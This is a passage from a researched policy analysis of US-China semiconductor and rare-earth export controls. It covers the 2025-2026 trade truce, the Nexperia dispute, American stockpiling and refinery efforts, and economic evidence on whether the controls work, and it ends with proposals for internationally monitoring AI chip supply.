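Even with a threshold of 0.1 per cent, the rule might not cover a whole lithography machine. A $250 million EUV machine would have to contain $250,000 of the listed rare earths to reach it. Replacement motors could reach it much more easily, and ASML's customers need spare parts for years. The notice lists magnets, targets and the parts that contain them, but its instructions to exporters also mention larger products made from those parts. Companies would have needed MOFCOM to clarify which products the rule covered.

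MOFCOM would have reviewed applications case by case if the rare earths were for making or developing chips past those thresholds, for the equipment and materials used to make them, or for AI with potential military uses. It would generally have refused foreign military users. Case-by-case review would have let Beijing decide how much to supply to companies such as TSMC and Samsung. Officials would also have learned who used which materials, and USCC warns that China can use such information to find further weak points.

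Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, objects that the rules cover many commercial goods whether or not they matter to national security. In SMM's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls*, MOFCOM replies that rare earths have both military and civilian uses and that such controls are common internationally. The notice lists fairly few goods, but they include parts used in a very wide range of products.

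China would have found the rule harder to enforce abroad than at home. USCC notes that China's powers over foreign companies are new and that companies may resist if American and Chinese rules conflict. But a manufacturer that depends on Chinese magnets has a strong reason to obey. China had already warned South Korean makers of batteries, transformers and electronics not to pass restricted minerals on to the United States.

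Trump responded on 10 October by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff and new controls on critical software.

### The dispute over Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024, so the affiliates rule also covered Nexperia.

In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, citing poor governance and risks to Europe's chip supply. In October an Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, as a Nexperia director and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent management, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

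China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of the company's shipments had come from its packaging and testing plant in Dongguan. Many of the wafers came from Europe, so each side controlled a step that the other needed. Within weeks, Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico.

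Packaging simple chips is much easier to replicate than making EUV machines. But car manufacturers have to test and approve replacement parts, so they could not easily switch for a few weeks or months, which was long enough for China to use the plant as leverage.

The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, but the court's restrictions remained. Nexperia's Chinese operation began looking for other wafer suppliers and has gradually rebuilt its supply chain. Nexperia's Dutch management sees this as an attempt to create a competitor. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese units for $2 billion (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). Wingtech rejects the allegations and says the Dutch managers discriminate against Chinese investors (Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026)).

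Wingtech is suing too, in Dongguan, for 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control. That month the Amsterdam court ordered it to withdraw claims it had filed in China and set penalties of up to €300 million for violating the court's measures. Wingtech plans to appeal. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 93 per cent lower than a year earlier.

### What each side gave up in November 2025

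Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, along with measures against Chinese shipping. TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) says the United States also dropped the threatened 100 per cent tariff and China agreed to help restart Nexperia's shipments.

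China suspended its October controls worldwide. The accounting firm EY (2025) reports that China also promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite that would benefit American users and their suppliers.

The two governments described these licences differently. The White House said they effectively removed the controls China had imposed in April, according to the South China Morning Post. But Pillsbury lists the April rules as still valid after the truce, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) says they remained in force in December 2026. An exporter with a general licence does not have to apply for each shipment, but MOFCOM can still refuse or delay approval.

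The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Country | Suspended | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Affiliates rule | Entity List, and the controls on chips, tools and memory |
| China | October 2025 rules, and the ban on most gallium and germanium sales to American buyers | April 2025 licences, and the ban on dual-use exports to the US military |

The military ban means the truce does little to help American weapons makers. A Virginia-class submarine contains about 4,200 kilograms of rare earths, according to the USCC.

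On paper, the United States gave up more than China, because its affiliates rule had been in force for about six weeks while most of China's October rules had not yet started. Those covering goods made abroad were due to begin on 1 December. But China's October rules could have done far more damage to American industry than the affiliates rule did to Chinese industry. Each country also kept the controls that hurt the other most: American limits on chipmaking tools and memory, and Chinese licensing of heavy rare earths.

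### Had security controls become bargaining material?

American officials had usually kept security controls separate from trade talks, but in 2025 they eased at least two in exchange for Chinese concessions. They restored sales of design software after China agreed to release more rare earths, and they suspended the affiliates rule in return for a delay to China's October controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*.

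The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) put the suspension of the affiliates rule into law. BIS had introduced the rule to stop listed companies from obtaining goods through their subsidiaries. That risk had not changed in six weeks, so the trade deal is the only convincing explanation for the suspension.

The administration was not willing to trade away every control. On 16 November 2026, a week after extending the truce and three days before Trump met Xi again, it issued its rule on renting AI chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster links the timing to concern about smuggling and the prospect of tougher questions from Congress. The administration seems more willing to give up new rules, or rules it introduced in response to China, than the main controls from 2022 to 2024.

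China bargains with its licences more openly. In October 2026 MOFCOM offered to keep making rare-earth approvals easier for Europe and asked European governments to help resolve licensing cases involving Chinese buyers of dual-use goods, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). Pairing the offer with this request suggests that China's licensing decisions depend on more than the military use of rare earths.

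Trading away an export control also gives suppliers less reason to spend money complying with the next one if they expect Washington to suspend it within months. China learned from the exchange that restricting minerals could get an American control lifted.

### The extension to January 2027

On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls, which was due to end the next day, to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that this was part of a wider extension of pauses on tariffs and other trade measures. China also extended its suspension of controls on 16 American organisations, though exporters must still apply for licences to supply them with dual-use goods (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)).

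The United States also suspended the affiliates rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended through 10 January. BIS has not repealed the rule, so it would not have to write a new one to bring it back.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their earlier meetings had produced new bodies to manage trade and investment and a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs. But they reached no new agreement in Shenzhen on tariffs, rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

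Congress could upset the truce before 10 January by passing the three chip bills in the defence bill.

### Shortages during the truce

American companies have waited more than six months for some export licences, according to CFi.CN's *稀土出口许可延迟加剧 关键矿产供应紧张引关注* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from September. China's yttrium exports to the United States were about half what they had been a year earlier. Yttrium, tungsten and indium phosphide (used in lasers for optical links) were scarce, and prices were near record highs.

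Chinese suppliers caused some of the delay. Since early August, several had stopped or refused shipments to American customers because they feared penalties for complying with international supply-chain checks. There were also signs of improvement, as some American companies had recently received several overdue licences at once.

These delays do not fit the White House's claim that general licences had effectively removed the April controls. Material was still reaching the United States, however, so the delays did not amount to an embargo. China can tighten or loosen supply by changing how quickly it approves applications, without announcing a new rule.

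Japan has fared worse. CFi.CN reports that China exported no terbium to Japan in the first eight months of 2026, although the report appeared before detailed customs figures for August would normally have been available. State-run Global Times reports that Japan's dysprosium imports fell 82 per cent in the first half of the year. Japan had spent 15 years reducing its overall dependence on China but made much less progress with heavy rare earths.

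In October Japanese officials and traders warned that a yttrium shortage could disrupt chip, car and defence production within months, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). They asked the United States to help persuade Beijing to relax its export restrictions. American chipmakers also have an interest in seeing the restrictions relaxed, because they buy tools and materials from Japan. A truce that covers only direct sales to the United States does not protect them from shortages at their Japanese suppliers.

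### A price floor for MP Materials

The main American response has been to support MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine. In 2019 the company sent 98 per cent of its rare earths to China for processing. It stopped those shipments in April 2025 but could still refine only about half of what it mined, according to the USCC.

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense invested $400 million in the company. It also guaranteed a price of at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium and praseodymium, the two main magnet metals. The government pays the difference when the market price is lower:

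payment = (guaranteed price − market price) × quantity

In August 2025 the price in China was $88 a kilogram. At that price, the guarantee would cost $22 a kilogram, or $22 million for every 1,000 tonnes.

The government's guarantee therefore lets MP Materials keep producing, at government expense, through the kind of price war that threatens new gallium plants. Producers without such a guarantee remain exposed.

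But the price floor covers two light rare earths that China had left out of its 2025 controls. It does not directly support the supply of dysprosium, terbium or yttrium, where shortages have been worse. MP Materials is using a $150 million government loan to help build a line for separating heavy rare earths, though ore from its Mountain Pass mine contains little of them. The company also plans to raise its magnet-making capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, with a new plant due to open in 2028.

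### Stockpiles and refineries in allied countries

Rare-earth oxides keep for years, so they are easier to stockpile than photoresist. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a minerals reserve for manufacturers with about $12 billion in government loans and private money. Finding material for the reserve is difficult because few countries other than China produce heavy rare earths. China has also warned foreign companies that it may cut off their supply if they stockpile rare earths, according to a Financial Times report cited by USCC.

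The Australian company Lynas, which Japan helped finance after the 2010 dispute, is the most advanced alternative. It began producing separated dysprosium oxide in Malaysia in May 2025 and terbium oxide a month later. Its new line can process up to 1,500 tonnes a year of mixed medium and heavy rare earths, but only part of that is dysprosium and terbium.

Another Australian company, Iluka, is building a refinery at Eneabba in Western Australia with a large government loan. The refinery is designed to produce up to 17,500 tonnes of light and heavy rare-earth oxides a year and was due to start in 2027.

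New refineries may take longer than planned to reach full output, because operators have to learn how to keep hundreds of tanks in balance. New mines take even longer. USCC puts the average time from discovery to production at 16.5 years for critical minerals, so most supply before 2030 will have to come from deposits that companies already know well.

Some of these projects also depend on the truce lasting. China has suspended its October rules, which cover separation equipment and common extractants, so a refinery under construction can buy both from China more easily than it could if the rules returned. Companies that expect the truce to end have good reason to order what they need before 10 January.

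## Whether the controls work: measured effects and competing positions

American chip controls could succeed in at least four ways:

- They could leave Chinese companies with less computing power for AI than they would otherwise have.
- They could delay Chinese progress in chips or AI.
- They could give Washington something to trade for concessions.
- They could keep AI chip production in few enough places for governments to supervise it later.

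These aims conflict because a government can bargain only with a control it is prepared to lift, and lifting it ends the delay. In 2025, the United States lifted its halt on design software exports as part of such a bargain.

Economists have mostly studied how the controls affected companies and trade.

### What American suppliers lost

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. It compares them with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The study follows both groups from three years before a listing to three years after, in order to remove changes that affected both.

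The affected suppliers' revenue fell 8.6 per cent relative to the comparison group, and their employment fell 6.6 per cent. Their capital spending did not fall significantly. Their share prices dropped 2.5 per cent in the 20 days after a listing, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion in total.

Suppliers also became warier of Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with these customers than the comparison group did, and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones in China. They did not make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries within three years.

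The share-price and accounting data end in 2022, so these results mostly reflect listings of particular companies and capture little of the effect of the broad controls that began that October. The $130 billion is investors' estimate of future losses, made within weeks of each listing. Since then, the AI boom has given many chip companies more orders than they can fill.

Critics of the controls argue that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research, but the evidence for this is thin. A 2024 Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) study by Andreas Schumacher, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), found no negative effect on innovation across thirty firms. The costs could still spread as controls expand. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

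### What happened to trade in chips and tools

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the more recent controls. It uses monthly trade figures for 32 categories of chips, tools and materials from January 2017 to August 2024 to compare exports of restricted products to China with exports of unrestricted products and exports to other countries.

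American chip exports to China fell about 21 per cent relative to the comparison, though the estimate is only weakly significant. It is also a poor guide to AI chips, because the customs categories mix advanced chips with ordinary ones and American export figures omit many of Nvidia's processors, which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

Other countries' exports of chipmaking tools to China rose 66 per cent, or roughly $11.45 billion a year. The European Union's exports rose 139 per cent and Japan's rose 65 per cent, while Taiwan's fell.

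The American controls may not have caused all of that increase. The method accounts for changes in China's overall imports and in each exporter's worldwide sales of a product. It can't account for a boom in Chinese demand for chipmaking tools, such as the rush to equip fabs for older chips and to buy before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. But China's total imports of tools clearly rose. Until mid-2024, the controls changed where China bought its tools without reducing how much it bought.

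### What happened to Chinese companies

The Entity List has hurt the companies on it. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study by economists at the American research organisation MITRE, compares the finances of listed and unlisted Chinese companies from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent. It had no significant effect on solvency, so most listed companies shrank without going bankrupt.

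BIS lists companies in strategic industries, which might have developed differently from others even without the controls. Albertson and colleagues also could not see whether listed companies had set up related firms to get round the controls. Some of the lost revenue may therefore have moved to unlisted affiliates, which the suspended affiliates rule was meant to cover.

The evidence on Chinese innovation is mixed. Albertson and colleagues cite four recent papers that find listing increased companies' innovation, patent filings or research intensity. But research intensity is usually research spending divided by revenue, so it can rise even when research spending doesn't. If a company lost 58 per cent of its revenue and kept its research budget unchanged, its research intensity would be 2.4 times as high (1 ÷ 0.42).

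By contrast, *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, finds that American sanctions reduced patenting by Chinese firms with American collaborators and by American firms with Chinese ones. The effect may depend on what a company loses, since being unable to buy a part gives it a reason to invent a replacement, while losing research partners leaves it with fewer people to invent one.

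American companies have also become less willing to patent in China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that their patent applications there fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields relative to other fields.

### The gap in computing power

None of these studies measures computing power for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. China shared the other 29 per cent with the remaining American companies and the rest of the world, so the five American companies had at least 2.4 times as much as China, and the true ratio must be considerably higher.

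Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Huawei will probably make 600,000 to 800,000 accelerators in all of 2026, with the processing power of about 470,000 to 630,000 H100s, or roughly a third of what OpenAI already had.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, compared with 1.9 gigawatts for all of OpenAI's computing in 2025.

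Export controls explain only part of the gap. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). American companies would probably have bought far more chips than Chinese companies even without controls, although these figures leave out Chinese state funding.

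### Why Chinese models can stay close

The Next Web reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent in 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. In *AI*, a November 2026 newsletter, Parekh (2026) put the American lead at three to six months and expected it to grow to nine. Ahmed (2026) also gives a figure of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

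One reason is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from 3-fold to 60-fold, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A lab with less computing power can therefore match today's leading model after a delay:

delay in years = log(leader's computing power ÷ follower's computing power) ÷ log(yearly reduction)

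| Yearly reduction in computing needed | Delay with a fifth of the leader's computing power | Delay with a tenth | Extra delay from halving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 17.6 months | 25.2 months | 7.6 months |
| 10-fold | 8.4 months | 12.0 months | 3.6 months |
| 60-fold | 4.7 months | 6.7 months | 2.0 months |

The delay is shorter if the follower keeps adding chips, and longer if it has to rediscover methods that the leader keeps secret.

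A country's total computing power also differs from the amount its labs use to train models. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top labs, and OpenAI used only about half of its own for research and training in 2025. A Chinese lab can put most of its chips into training one good model, but this leaves fewer for experiments and for serving customers, and a comparison of the best models will not show that.

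Finally, Chinese labs have relied on American technology. Besides smuggled and rented chips, Parekh points to distillation from American models. In November 2026, the new American rule on rented chips and American labs' crackdown on distillation threatened two of these sources. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that Chinese developers had long relied on such tactics.

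### The case for tightening the controls

Supporters of tighter controls argue that delaying a rival even briefly could be very valuable while AI is advancing quickly. If AI systems take over much of the research that improves AI, a country six months ahead could use its better systems to extend its lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats this possibility as central to the debate over whether Washington should bargain with its controls or enforce them strictly.

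FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the controls also raise Chinese companies' costs, because those companies need more chips, electricity and space to match American performance. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* recommends a ban on sales of advanced AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools to buyers based in China, along with location checks and more money for enforcement.

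But the faster AI methods improve, the less delay a chip shortage causes. If the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls 60-fold a year, halving China's computing power delays its progress by only two months.

Supporters can reasonably answer that the formula covers the time needed to train one model of a given quality, but automated research would also depend on how many copies of that model a country could run. With five times as many chips, the United States could run about five times as many AI researchers. Total computing power would then matter more than it does today, and the small gap between the best models would be a poor guide to who was ahead.

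### The case that controls only buy time

*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. It recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* also supports some restrictions, accepting that keeping the most advanced chips from China makes sense for national security.

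In *Chips, China and Choke Points*, a 2025 law journal article, Steinfeld argues that the controls hurt American companies in research and chip design, their strongest areas, and encourage China to develop technology that Washington cannot control.

Wessner and those who want tighter controls disagree mainly about how long the competition will last. If the next five years are decisive, a temporary lead may be enough, since forecasts suggest that China won't make advanced chips at scale with its own lithography machines until the 2030s. If AI's effects build gradually over several decades, an independent Chinese chip industry could harm the United States more than the delay helped it.

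### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It adopted a national semiconductor policy in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts public funding since then at about $150 billion. China aimed to supply 70 per cent of its own chips by the end of 2025 but reached about 30 per cent.

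CSIS argues that Chinese toolmakers lacked willing customers until the controls made foreign suppliers look unreliable. Despite years of state support, they had only 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls. Their share was 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025.

The timing is consistent with an effect of the controls, but Chinese tools were also improving, and the government was telling fabs to buy them, which it might have done without the controls. CSIS also links a 9.8 per cent fall in China's chip output in 2022 to the controls, but the broad restrictions began only in October, so most of that fall must have had other causes.

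Some of China's growth came from the earlier policy. Bonnet and colleagues find that its share of world chip production rose sharply in 2023. Fabs take years to plan and build, so companies must have started most of the fabs behind that rise before October 2022.

An older rule provides a better test. In 2006 BIS proposed restricting exports to China of 77 categories of goods with military uses, but dropped 18 before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 restricted categories with companies that had imported only the other 18. National industrial policy applied to both groups, so it is less likely to explain differences between them.

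Companies affected by the rule increased their research spending by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent relative to unaffected companies. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before.

This is good evidence that controls can increase innovation. But affected companies' imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55 per cent, and patents do not show whether Chinese products were good enough to replace them. BIS also kept the goods with the most military value on its list, and Beijing may have given those goods extra support. The goods restricted in 2007 may also have been easier to replace than an EUV machine.

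Similarly, Crosignani and colleagues find that Chinese companies on the Entity List formed more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than unlisted companies did, and that the listed companies' total number of suppliers did not change significantly.

The controls have probably sped up China's push for semiconductor self-sufficiency, mainly by giving companies a reason to buy Chinese products and develop their own. In the study of the 2007 rule, most of the increase in innovation came from companies not owned by the state. The goal of self-sufficiency, the money and many of the fabs predate the controls. These studies cannot show how many years sooner China will succeed because of the controls.

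Lifting the controls might not slow China's push for self-sufficiency. Gregory Allen of CSIS argued in a report described in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2024) that no American policy would persuade China to stop removing American companies from its chip-equipment supply chain. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H20 and H200 supports his argument. The risk of speeding up Chinese self-sufficiency is therefore a stronger argument against new controls on goods that China still buys freely than for repealing existing ones.

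### Keeping the supply chain concentrated

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided it was too dangerous. He describes an international agreement that would ban training above a set amount of computing power. Countries would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made powerful models easier to train. They would also check each other's compliance.

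Because the supply chain is concentrated today, inspectors under such an agreement would need to watch only a few fabs, memory makers and equipment suppliers to know how many advanced AI chips the world was making. Barnett considers this much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold, and thinks governments would struggle to regain the ability to track production once they lost it.

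This goal does not clearly favour tighter or looser controls. Restrictions on chipmaking tools keep advanced production out of China for now. But if they lead China to build a complete supply chain of its own, the current suppliers will no longer be able to limit world production. Inspectors could still monitor a few large Chinese fabs if Beijing agreed, and Barnett's plan would need that agreement anyway. Smuggling is harmful under either policy because it leaves no reliable record of where the chips are.

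The technology for checking how countries use their chips is also immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 methods. Governments can already use cloud companies' billing records and monitor electricity use, but the methods a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters inside chips, are the least developed. Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work began at the end of 2026, they would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, around the time forecasters expect China to be making advanced chips with its own immersion machines.

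More efficient training could also defeat the agreement. If the computing power needed fell 3-fold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need about 1,200 in four years. If it fell 10-fold a year, the model would need only 10, and inspectors would have little chance of finding them. Barnett's plan therefore restricts research as well as chips, though governments would find research much harder to monitor.

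China would also have to trust a system built on companies that Washington has used against it. Records of what each factory makes and whose tools it uses would help inspectors enforce the agreement, but they would also help American officials target their next controls.
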